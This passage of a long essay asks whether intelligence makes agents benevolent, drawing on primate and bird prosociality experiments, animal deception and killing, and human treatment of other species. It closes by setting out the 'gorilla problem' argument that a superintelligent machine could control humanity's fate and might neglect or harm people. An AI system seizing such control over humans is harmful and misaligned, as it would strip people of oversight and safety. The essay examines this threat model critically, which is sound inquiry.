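| Species | Brain | Body | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | 8 g | 0.35 kg | 1.3 |
| Capuchin monkey | 70 g | 3 kg | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 490 g | 120 kg | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 45 kg | 2.6 |
| Human | 1,350 g | 65 kg | 7.0 |

This measure ranks capuchin monkeys as slightly cleverer than chimpanzees and much cleverer than gorillas, which few primatologists believe. *To Merge or not*, a comparison of how primates act together, cites evidence that overall brain size predicts primates' cognitive abilities better than brain size relative to body size does. But overall brain size is still a poor guide to the intelligence of whales.

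Some researchers count neurons instead. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, while the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more than twice as many as ours. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and crows pack their neurons so densely that some have as many in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains.

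Another way to compare animals' intelligence is to give them problems to solve. MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 36 species on self-control. In one task, an animal could see food inside a transparent tube and had to reach in from the open end instead of bumping into the side. Species with larger brains generally did better. But Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the tube task, even though a raven's brain weighs less than a twentieth as much as a chimpanzee's. Animals may also fail such tasks because of fear, lack of hunger or unfamiliarity with transparent objects.

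Even with a perfect measure, related species would not be independent data points. Suppose ten species of marmoset have small brains and share food, and ten species of macaque have larger brains and don't. These are not twenty separate pieces of evidence that small brains go with generosity, because the marmosets may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. In that case the two traits came together only once, perhaps by coincidence. Researchers deal with this through *phylogenetic regression*, which uses the species' family tree to work out how similar they should be by descent alone. This prevents researchers from counting one evolutionary event ten times, but it doesn't give them more independent cases.

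### Why clever animals might or might not be kind

According to the *Machiavellian intelligence* hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mostly to outwit each other. A monkey in a big group does better if she can keep track of who is allied with whom, win useful friends and mislead rivals. If the hypothesis is right, larger-brained species should deceive and manipulate more. They might also be generous, but mainly towards animals that could help them.

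Other researchers think kindness evolved for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In *cooperative breeding*, animals other than the mother help carry and feed the young. Where infants depend on this help, natural selection favours animals that offer food without waiting for anyone to beg. According to the *self-domestication* hypothesis, kindness is a by-product of selection against aggression. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the foxes that were least fearful of people and least aggressive towards them, and after some generations many of the foxes wagged their tails and sought human company. Supporters of the hypothesis think something similar happened in the wild to bonobos, and perhaps to our own ancestors, when aggressive individuals left fewer offspring.

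Both accounts predict that generosity will depend on childcare or tolerance, regardless of brain size. Tameness and brain size may even move in opposite directions, since domestic dogs, pigs and sheep have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors.

A third view is closer to the popular belief that intelligence makes agents good. To give food away, an animal may have to understand that another animal wants it and resist the urge to eat it. Both abilities could require a large brain, so on this view cleverer species should give more.

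### The group service test

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, compared these explanations by giving the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and human children. They placed a board with a food bowl on it outside the animals' cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the bowl within reach of the cage, but the bowl was too far away for her to reach while holding the handle. The board slid away when she let go, so only other members of the group could get the food.

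An animal might also pull the handle for fun, or in the hope of getting the food herself. Each group therefore had five sessions of 70 trials with food in the distant bowl and five sessions without it. Burkart and colleagues used only the last two food sessions, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling never fed them, and counted only deliveries by animals that pulled more often when there was food to give. If a group kept delivering food, the researchers covered the bowl's side of the cage with fine mesh so that no animal could take the food. An animal that pulled because the food attracted her should have kept pulling, while one that pulled to feed her companions should gradually have stopped.

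Burkart and colleagues then asked which features of a species best predicted how often its members fed each other. The table shows how far each predictor's score is from the best predictor's on AICc, a statistical measure that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Statisticians usually take a gap of more than 10 to mean that a model has almost no support compared with the best.

| Predictor | Gap, non-human primates | Gap, humans included |
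|---|---|---|
| How much others help the mother care for infants | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| How evenly the group shares access to food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting together | 23.6 | 29.4 |

Shared infant care was by far the best predictor of generosity. Among the non-human primates, species with larger brains were slightly less generous, but the link was weak and disappeared once Burkart and colleagues accounted for infant care. This counts against the view that generosity requires a large brain. Marmosets, whose brains are no bigger than a walnut, regularly fed each other, while chimpanzees rarely did.

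The human participants were kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven, who took the test without their teachers in the room. Their results were close to what the trend among other primates predicts for a species with as much shared childcare as ours. So we don't need our exceptional intelligence to explain why humans are generous in this sort of test, though young children are not the best evidence of how human intelligence affects generosity.

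The finding has two weaknesses. First, the generous monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, belong to one family, so their generosity may have evolved only once. Second, the results for each species might have been different if Burkart and colleagues had tested other groups. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by one group each, and asks whether the result would hold with several groups of every species. The chimpanzee research shows why the second weakness is serious.

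Burkart and colleagues also suggest that shared childcare came before much of what is distinctive about human thinking. Apes were already good at solving problems for themselves, and a new willingness to help may have led our ancestors to share goals, teach and eventually talk. If so, kindness helped to make us intelligent instead of the reverse. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, a reply, objects to the related claim that shared childcare explains our large brains. Marmosets and tamarins also share childcare, but their brains are small for their body weight, and the extra help seems to have led to more offspring instead of larger brains.

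### Chimpanzees and bonobos

In two studies, chimpanzees showed no generosity toward each other. Researchers had expected some concern, because chimpanzees are among our closest relatives and do well on many tests of intelligence. Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, used a test now called the *prosocial choice task*, in which a chimpanzee chose between two options that gave her the same amount of food. One option also fed a chimpanzee on the other side of the apparatus. According to Science News' *Chimps indifferent to others’ welfare*, the study covered 18 adults at two sites. They were no more likely to choose the generous option when another chimpanzee was there than when the other side was empty, even though they had lived with their partners for years. Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do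 not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, tested two populations and again found no generosity.

An animal that ignores the other side of an apparatus may not care about her partner, or she may not understand what her choice does. Later experiments with different designs found more generosity. Horner and colleagues (2011) let seven female chimpanzees choose between coloured tokens, and the chimpanzees preferred the colour that also fed their partner. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees made generous choices under some conditions, much as seven-year-old children did, while five-year-olds did not. Both the chimpanzees and the seven-year-olds became more generous after others were generous to them, so their behaviour depended on experience as well as ability.

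Chimpanzees were also more generous when they could choose whom to help. For *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues installed a button and a fountain about five metres apart in the enclosures of a Zambian sanctuary. Juice flowed only while a chimpanzee pressed the button, so the one pressing was too far away to drink. The 29 chimpanzees who regularly used the button pressed it more as the weeks passed, and less when the juice came out beyond everyone's reach.

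This is better evidence of generosity than Silk and colleagues found, though van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that they cannot say why the chimpanzees shared. After about a third of the 3,636 presses, the chimpanzee went to the fountain, apparently hoping for a drink, but the result held without those presses. The groups also differed greatly. Chimpanzees in the more tolerant groups shared with more companions, while those in the least tolerant group favoured their relatives more. All the chimpanzees belonged to one species, so differences in brain size between species cannot explain the differences between groups.

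#### Whether bonobos are gentler

Bonobos have a reputation as the peaceful apes, and their brains are about the same size as chimpanzees'. If self-domestication had made them kinder, they should have done well in the food tests. Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that young bonobos helped a stranger get food even when the stranger did not ask. But Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, found no prosociality in a group of 13 at a Belgian zoo.

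Seven of these bonobos took the prosocial choice task after showing that they understood the apparatus. They chose the option that fed two animals 53 per cent of the time when a companion could get the extra food and 49 per cent of the time when a plastic screen blocked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group service test, bonobos delivered food in 8 of 350 trials, or about 2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the chimpanzees that Burkart and colleagues tested. Three young bonobos made all eight deliveries. Verspeek and colleagues note that many of the earlier studies that found bonobos to be prosocial had mostly tested young animals, which may partly explain the species' reputation.

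The contrast between bonobos and chimpanzees is also less clear in larger samples. In *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023) put out food for 16 captive groups, 225 apes in all, and counted how many animals fed side by side. In both species, about 34 per cent of the group did so on average. Groups differed from one another much more than the two species did.

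Wild bonobos also fight often. Mouginot and colleagues (2024) followed males in three bonobo communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two chimpanzee communities in Tanzania. The male bonobos were aggressive 2.8 times as often as the male chimpanzees, and in both species the more aggressive males mated more. But male chimpanzees more often attacked in groups and more often attacked females, and their attacks are far more likely to kill. In records from decades of fieldwork, Wilson and colleagues (2014) counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos, though they had fewer bonobo communities to study.

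How gentle an ape species seems therefore depends on whether researchers count shared grapes, quarrels or killings. A peaceful species may share little food, and one that does share may kill members of neighbouring groups.

### Crows and parrots

Researchers can repeat the comparison in birds, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Birds also provide more cases of shared childcare. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* estimates that 15 to 25 per cent of bird species breed cooperatively, compared with about 3 per cent of mammals.

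Horn and colleagues (2020) built a seesaw version of the group service test for eight species of the crow family. When a bird landed on one perch, food rolled within reach of a second perch, and the food rolled away again when the bird left. Species that breed cooperatively were more generous, as were males in species that nest in colonies. Ravens are famous for solving difficult problems, but the smaller azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively, fed each other far more often than ravens did.

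In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) tested 39 parrots of four species with the seesaw. The table combines their results with rates from the earlier studies. Some rates cover all sessions and others only the last two, so small differences mean little.

| Species | Helpers feed the young | Trials in which another animal got food |
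|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | Yes | 61% |
| Chimpanzee | No | 12% |
| Macaque | No | 8% |
| Capuchin monkey | No | 3% |
| Bonobo | No | 2% |
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% |
| Raven | No | 21% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah (an Australian cockatoo) | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

All three species with helpers scored above 60 per cent, which fits the cooperative breeding account, but the results for the macaws and galahs do not. Brucks and colleagues suggest that tolerance and dependence on particular companions also matter, since birds gave more to the companions they preened and fed in daily life. But they tested only one group of each species and could not separate these explanations statistically.

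The results for African greys show how much depends on the test. Brucks and von Bayern (2020) had earlier put pairs of parrots in neighbouring compartments and given one bird tokens that only the other could exchange for food. Seven of the eight African greys passed their partner a token on the first trial, while blue-headed macaws hardly ever helped. On the seesaw, the order was reversed. The greys delivered food in 93 per cent of trials in the second session but only 17.5 per cent in the fourth, then recovered to 82.5 per cent when Brucks and colleagues repeated the test after a break. The greys in this group shared food less evenly than the other parrots did, so a few of them may have kept the rest away from the apparatus.

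Two galahs and two eclectus parrots learned to keep stepping on the perch, which brought forward the occasional trials in which they could feed themselves, so some of their apparent generosity may have been an attempt to get their own food sooner. Results for azure-winged magpies are also inconsistent, as Verspeek and colleagues cite another experiment in which the magpies showed no sign of generosity. Overall, the bird studies give some support to the idea that shared childcare promotes giving, but none to the idea that cleverer species give more.

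### Rats that free their companions

A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams, yet rats sometimes help each other in ways that look like compassion. Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow plastic tube. Opening the tube's door took some effort, and the rats weren't trained to do it. Within 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door and free their cagemate, while only 5 of 40 learned to open a tube that was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, rats usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat.

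The free rat might have wanted company more than to end her companion's distress. Bartal and colleagues found that rats kept opening the door even when it released the trapped rat into a separate compartment, but those rats had already learned to open it when doing so brought the two rats together. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) started with separate compartments and found that rats opened the door much more readily when it gave them company.

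A later experiment by Bartal and colleagues (2016) suggests that distress matters too. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug were less likely to free a trapped companion but still opened the tube to get chocolate. The free rat may want to relieve her companion's distress, or she may catch some of that distress and want to stop feeling it. In the second case, she would be just as satisfied if someone took the companion away.

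Whatever the motive, whom a rat helps depends on its upbringing. In another study by Bartal and colleagues (2014), white rats freed white strangers but not strangers from a black-hooded strain they had never lived with. White rats raised from birth with the hooded strain freed hooded strangers but not white ones. This change in whom they helped came from living with different companions and required no increase in intelligence.

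### Deception and killing

The Machiavellian hypothesis predicts that animals with larger brains will deceive each other more, and the evidence supports this. The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten asked primatologists for examples of animals misleading each other. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a nutritious root, then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. Byrne and Corp (2004) compared how often such reports came from different primates, allowing for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its complex processing, deceived each other more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain predicted deception.

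Anecdotes are weak evidence, and an observer who thinks apes are clever may see a trick in behaviour that she would call an accident in a lemur. Still, deception is the only social behaviour discussed here that clearly increased with a measure of brain size. We would expect this increase if intelligence mainly helps animals get what they want. The baboon needed intelligence to make his mother attack an innocent neighbour, just as the con artist needed it to befriend the widower before she robbed him.

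Animals with large brains sometimes kill infants of their own species. Patterson and colleagues (1998) examined eight young bottlenose dolphins found dead off north-east Scotland and concluded that other bottlenose dolphins had killed five of them. A mother who loses her calf can become pregnant again sooner, so a male who kills another male's calf may improve his own chance of fathering the next one. Lions and many monkeys kill infants in similar circumstances. Dolphins have some of the largest brains for their body size, but they are no gentler in this respect than less intelligent animals.

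Gómez and colleagues (2016) made the broadest comparison of killing within species, using the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of the same species caused about 0.3 per cent of deaths, including through infanticide and fights between groups. Such killing was rare among bats and whales but common among primates, and it was more frequent in species that live in groups and defend territories. They estimated from our place in the family tree that about 2 per cent of deaths among the first humans would have been killings by other humans.

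These figures do not show that large brains cause violence. Whales have the largest brains of any animals, although their killings may go unseen in deep water. Researchers also watch chimpanzees much more closely than bats. Chimpanzees and bonobos have brains of similar size, but the chimpanzee rate was about 4.5 per cent and the bonobo rate about 0.7 per cent. Territory and social life seem to explain more of the variation than intelligence does.

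The meerkat was the most violent species in the comparison, with other meerkats causing nearly one death in five. Meerkats weigh less than a kilogram and breed cooperatively, with helpers that guard, feed and even suckle pups that are not their own. But the dominant female often kills the pups of lower-ranking females, some of whom then help to raise hers. Shared childcare can make animals generous to their companions while also giving a dominant animal a reason to kill the young of lower-ranking ones.

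## How humans and other animals treat less intelligent species

Kindness within a species is mostly between animals of similar power. Even a low-ranking chimpanzee can bite, find allies or join another group. The difference in power between species is often far greater. A chicken cannot bargain with a farmer or take revenge on him, and Hume thought people had this kind of power over animals in general. Humans are also the most intelligent animals, so if intelligence tends to make agents benevolent, our treatment of other species should show it.

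### Animals killed for food

The table gives recent estimates of how many animals people kill for food and other products each year.

| Animals | Killed per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | About 133 billion (86–181 billion) | 2022 |
| Farmed crustaceans, such as shrimp | About 630 billion (310–950 billion) | 2022 |
| Wild fish | 1,100–2,200 billion | Average for 2000–2019 |

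The count of land animals comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The count amounts to nearly 11 animals per person. It rose by about 1.85 per cent in 2024, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. The figures for farmed fish and crustaceans come from Fishcount, which estimates how many aquatic animals people kill. These ranges are wide because governments report fish by weight, so researchers divide the tonnage by the typical weight of each species.

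The count of land animals is also too low. It leaves out the male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*) and animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter (Our World in Data, *Animal Welfare*).

About 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, according to an estimate reported by the food news site Green Queen. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or ice slurry, even though equipment exists to stun them first.

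Farming has also changed which animals exist. Livestock and pets make up 59 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Nearly all of the 59 per cent is livestock. The estimate for wild mammals is uncertain, but Our World in Data says their share would stay far below 10 per cent under any reasonable assumptions.

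### The loss of large mammals

People were probably wiping out animals long before they farmed them. At least 161 species of large mammals have died out in the past 50,000 years, according to the science magazine Cosmos. Extinction was most common among the largest species. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. The lost species included giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant and a giant marsupial.

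Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions and that climate mattered little. The extinctions happened at different times in different places, and large animals repeatedly disappeared after people arrived or settled more densely. Nothing comparable had happened in at least 30 million years, although the climate had changed many times. Losses were moderate in Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for longest, and almost total in Australia.

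Genetic evidence also supports this conclusion. A shrinking population leaves traces in its descendants' DNA, so researchers can use the genomes of living animals to estimate how numerous their ancestors were. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* applied this method to 139 surviving species and found that 91 per cent had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate. However, Svenning and several of his co-authors also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check on their conclusion.

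Other researchers are less sure. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found opinion still deeply divided. It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists tended to see the question as open and often suspected a combination of causes. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* points to evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. It seems likely that humans caused many of the losses, perhaps most, but some of the populations they hunted were already vulnerable.

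The record is clearer for recent centuries. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, reports that slightly under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild over about 520 years. Populations can also collapse without the species going extinct. The combined weight of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

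### Harm that people intend, accept or fail to notice

Very little of this harm comes from hatred or cruelty. People have sometimes set out to destroy a species, as when the government of Tasmania paid bounties for more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. But even these farmers were trying to protect their sheep, and would presumably have left thylacines alone if the animals had eaten something else.

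More often, people accept harm to animals as a side effect of getting something they want. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews set their nets around the dolphins to catch the tuna. The crews didn't want to kill the dolphins, but in 1986 about 130,000 died in the nets. Similarly, a factory farmer intends to kill his chickens but has no wish for them to live in a crowded shed. He accepts their discomfort because more space costs money, and customers accept it when they choose the cheaper chicken.

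People can harm other species without noticing. Motorists rarely think about the insects on their windscreens, and ice age hunters may not have known that they were exterminating anything. Suppose that 10,000 giant sloths live in a region, and that they breed so slowly that their numbers can grow by at most 3 per cent a year. If hunters kill 5 per cent a year, the population shrinks by about 2 per cent a year. The sloths die out after about 450 years, but after the first ten there are still about 8,200, and the hunters could easily blame the decline on bad weather.

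Most animals that people kill die from harm that people accept or don't notice. An agent can do enormous damage to a weaker species without any ill will towards it, just by caring more about something else.

### Where people have protected animals

People have also done a great deal for animals, sometimes making considerable sacrifices to do so. Their motives matter, because protecting an animal only while it is useful to them or easy to protect is not really benevolence.

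**Pets.** There are perhaps a billion dogs and 600 million cats in the world, though the dog figure includes feral animals and Our World in Data considers it on the high side. Dogs originally guarded and hunted for people, and cats caught mice. Most modern owners get no such service, yet many pay for surgery on an old dog. Their concern is real and usually comes from affection, but it has limits. Buyers find flat faces endearing, so breeders have given bulldogs and pugs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

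**Conservation.** Since the early 1960s, the number of grey wolves in Europe has risen by more than 1,800 per cent and the number of beavers by more than 16,000 per cent. These percentages are so large partly because few animals were left at the start. Svenning and colleagues attribute the recoveries to greater tolerance. These have mostly been in rich regions, where few people now depend on sheep and farmers have abandoned much poor land, so tolerating these animals also requires less sacrifice than it used to. Conservationists often care more about species than about individual animals. For example, they poison rats on islands to save rare seabirds, although a rat can suffer as much as a rarer animal.

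Industrial whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which governments had set up to manage the industry, voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. By then few large whales were left to catch, and vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil, so most countries gave up little. But the commission kept the ban even after scientists worked out how whalers could catch some of the more abundant minke whales without endangering the population. Many of its members had come to think that killing whales was wrong, partly because of campaigns that featured whales' songs and intelligence. Even so, the Weizmann Institute of Science reports that the combined weight of marine mammals is only about 40 million tonnes, down from 130 million in 1850.

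**Great apes.** In 1999 New Zealand restricted experiments on great apes to those that benefit the animal or its species. The United States continued to use chimpanzees in medical research. In 2011 an expert committee concluded that most of this research was unnecessary, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health decided to retire its last research chimpanzees. Concern for intelligent animals so like us was clearly part of the reason, and this is one of the best cases of intelligence helping an animal. But the decisive American step came after scientists had found that they could manage without chimpanzees, and mice, which scientists still find useful, have received no comparable protection.

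**Recognition in law.** European Union treaty law has described animals as sentient (able to feel) since 2009. It requires governments to pay full regard to animals' welfare in areas such as farming, while respecting religious rites and cultural traditions. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates, and also crabs, lobsters and octopuses, which Parliament added after the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review of the scientific evidence. People don't keep lobsters for company, and including them brought no one financial gain, so this looks like moral conviction. It also required little sacrifice, because the Act set up a committee to examine whether ministers consider animals' welfare but did not ban any way of treating them.

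### Whether more intelligent people treat animals better

*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) used data from a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970. It compared the IQ scores of 8,170 of them at age 10 with the diets they reported at 30. Of these, 366 (4.5 per cent) said they were vegetarian, though about a third of those also said they ate fish or chicken. The vegetarians had scored about 5 points higher than the others as children.

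Gale and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ was associated with 1.38 times the odds of being vegetarian. Vegetarians were also more likely to be women, to come from a higher social class and to have more qualifications. After adjustment for these differences, the figure fell to 1.20, which was still unlikely to be due to chance. Intelligence may lead people to give up meat partly through education, in which case the adjusted figure is too low. But the association may also reflect differences the study did not adjust for. For example, clever children may have met more vegetarians when they grew up.

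Even with the unadjusted link, most intelligent people would still eat meat. If the odds of being vegetarian are 4.5 to 95.5 at an IQ of 100 and are multiplied by 1.38 for every 15 points above that, someone with an IQ of 130 has about an 8 per cent chance of being vegetarian. The study doesn't establish how many of the vegetarians were thinking of the animals, since people also give up meat for their health. The nine vegans, who avoided all animal products and so gave up the most, had below-average childhood scores, but they are too few to support any conclusion.

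Psychologists have also studied *speciesism*, the practice of giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure it. People with more speciesist attitudes also tended to be more racist and sexist, and were less willing to give money or time to help animals. Other research has linked racism with lower intelligence, but this doesn't show that intelligent people are less speciesist, because two traits that each correlate modestly with a third may not correlate with each other.

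More direct evidence suggests that reasoning does not reliably lead people to favour animals. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, asked some people to rely on emotion and others to think carefully before choosing whom to help. Those who thought carefully showed a stronger preference for humans over animals and a weaker preference for dogs over other animals.

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave dilemmas to children aged five to nine and to adults. Many of the children would rather save several dogs than one human, while almost all the adults would save one human even over 100 dogs. Adults reason much better than six-year-olds, but this did not lead them to care more about animals relative to people. They may have understood something about the value of human life that children miss, or they may have learned to rank species as their society does.

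### Pigs and dogs

People might also treat a more intelligent animal better, because they may respect a mind more like their own. Pigs and dogs make a good test of this, since both learn quickly and recognise individuals. Croney and Boysen (2021) taught four pigs to move a cursor on a screen by working a joystick with their snouts. A pig has about 300 million neurons in its cortex, which puts it between the two most popular pets, cats (about 250 million) and dogs (more than 400 million).

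Intelligence alone does not determine how people treat animals. Pigs are about as intelligent as cats and dogs, but people often treat them worse. In much of the United States, farmers can legally keep a pregnant sow for months in a stall too narrow for her to turn around. An owner who did the same to a dog would risk prosecution for cruelty.

People say that an animal's intelligence matters morally, but in two studies they set this principle aside when it was inconvenient, as did the students who assessed dangerous foreign cars. *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016) told participants that an animal was highly intelligent and asked how much moral concern it deserved. The information raised their concern for tapirs, which they had never eaten, and for an invented animal, but made no difference to their concern for pigs. In the other study, people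 expected that learning about pigs' intelligence would change their minds, but those who actually learned about it didn't change theirs.

People's attachment to a species can change how they treat it, even when its intelligence has not changed. In January 2024, after dogs had become common pets in South Korea, the country's parliament voted to ban breeding and slaughtering them for meat from 2027. South Koreans still eat pork, as do people in most countries where eating dogs is considered barbaric.

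In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues found in six studies with 2,217 participants that people gave more moral weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but most still put humans ahead of animals with equal or greater capacities. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected a petition to move Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, to a sanctuary. Happy had passed a mirror self-recognition test, which few animals pass. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent, but ruled that the right to challenge unlawful confinement belongs to humans.

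### How other intelligent animals behave

Humans may be unusual, so it helps to look at how other clever animals treat weaker species. Chimpanzees eat mostly fruit but also hunt monkeys, small antelopes and birds. At Taï in Ivory Coast and Ngogo in Uganda, they search for prey and listen for its calls. Their favourite prey at Ngogo is the red colobus monkey, whose numbers there fell by almost 90 per cent between 1975 and 2007. Researchers think hunting by chimpanzees was the main cause. Like ice-age hunters, chimpanzees can apparently deplete a species without planning to.

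Chimpanzees have also killed gorillas, which are close to them in intelligence and much larger. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes the first two known cases, both from Loango National Park in Gabon. In February 2019, a party of 18 chimpanzees came across five gorillas and attacked them for most of an hour. In December, a party of 27 attacked seven gorillas. The silverbacks and most of the other adults escaped, but each time the chimpanzees seized an infant from its mother and killed it. An adult female chimpanzee ate almost all of one of the infants.

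Chimpanzees and gorillas had met peacefully at Loango several times before the attacks, sometimes feeding in the same tree. Southern and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may have been hunting, defending territory or competing for food, since both species eat much of the same fruit, but two attacks are too few to show which. At Goualougo in the Republic of Congo, young gorillas and chimpanzees have played together, so hostility isn't inevitable. The infants at Loango died because the chimpanzees outnumbered the gorillas protecting them, and the gorillas' intelligence did little to help.

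Humpback whales provide the best-known evidence of kindness between wild species. When orcas hunt seals, sea lions or the calves of other whales, humpbacks sometimes charge at the orcas and slap them with their tails and flippers. In Antarctica, a humpback rolled onto its back and lifted a seal out of the water on its chest as orcas closed in. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2017) collects 115 accounts of encounters between humpbacks and orcas. Only 11 per cent of the attacks that humpbacks interfered with were on other humpbacks.

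When humpback whales interfere with orcas hunting seals, it looks like compassion, but there is a simpler explanation. Orcas kill humpback calves, so a humpback that rushes towards the sound of hunting orcas will sometimes save a relative. She may not know what the orcas are attacking until she arrives. Pitman and colleagues think the behaviour started this way, but they point out that humpbacks often carried on after they could see that the victim was a seal, so altruism, even if unintentional, could not be ruled out. People are also more likely to report a dramatic rescue than a humpback that swam past. The orcas that hunt the seals are at least as good at solving problems as humpbacks.

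### What seems to govern treatment

Five influences explain most of these cases better than intelligence does.

| Influence | Animals that fared worse | Animals that fared better |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | Thylacines, and perhaps the gorillas at Loango | Wolves in Europe, once fewer people depended on sheep |
| Usefulness | Chickens, whose bodies people want | Horses, until engines replaced them |
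| Cost of care | Farmed fish, which farmers could pay to stun | Chimpanzees that laboratories no longer needed |
| Emotional attachment | Pigs, which few people know as individuals | Dogs and cats |
| Moral conviction | Rats that conservationists poison to save seabirds | Lobsters under British law |

Being useful to people protects a species much better than it protects individual animals. Because people want to eat chickens, the species is in no danger of extinction, and few of the birds live beyond a couple of months. A useful animal is well off only if people need it to be healthy and content, as a rider needs a horse to be.

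Moral conviction has the most effect when acting on it requires little sacrifice. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a law that required more space for hens, pigs and calves. In 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, which would have gone further and covered imported food. The two electorates differ in many ways, and Switzerland already had stricter rules, but both results fit the idea that many people will pay something to reduce animals' suffering, though not very much. The tuna industry is similar. After boycotts, new rules and better ways of releasing dolphins from nets, crews were killing only around 2,000 dolphins a year by the late 1990s, and people were still eating tuna.

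The size of the intelligence gap cannot explain these changes, because it stayed the same while they happened. Wolves and laboratory chimpanzees were as clever in 1960 as they are today. The gap also explains little about which animals suffer most. Whalers killed more than 700,000 sperm whales in the twentieth century, despite their huge brains. Human intelligence mattered because it gave people ships and harpoon guns that whales could not defend themselves against. Once an animal is helpless, the size of the gap makes little difference. An animal's intelligence can still win it sympathy, as it did for chimpanzees and dolphins, but mostly when people don't much want what they would have to give up.

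## What the treatment of animals tells us about machines

A gorilla is several times stronger than a man, yet whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that our own fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem", and Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, gives one of the more detailed replies to it. We can set out the argument in four steps:

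1. Humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. Humans often neglect or harm gorillas.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas.
4. So a superintelligence would control our fate, and it might neglect or harm us.

The conclusion makes one claim about power and another about motive, and the first could be true without the second. A surgeon has complete power over an unconscious patient and normally uses it to heal her. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas concerned only power. His doubts about a machine's motives came mainly from the orthogonality thesis.

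### Whether intelligence brings power

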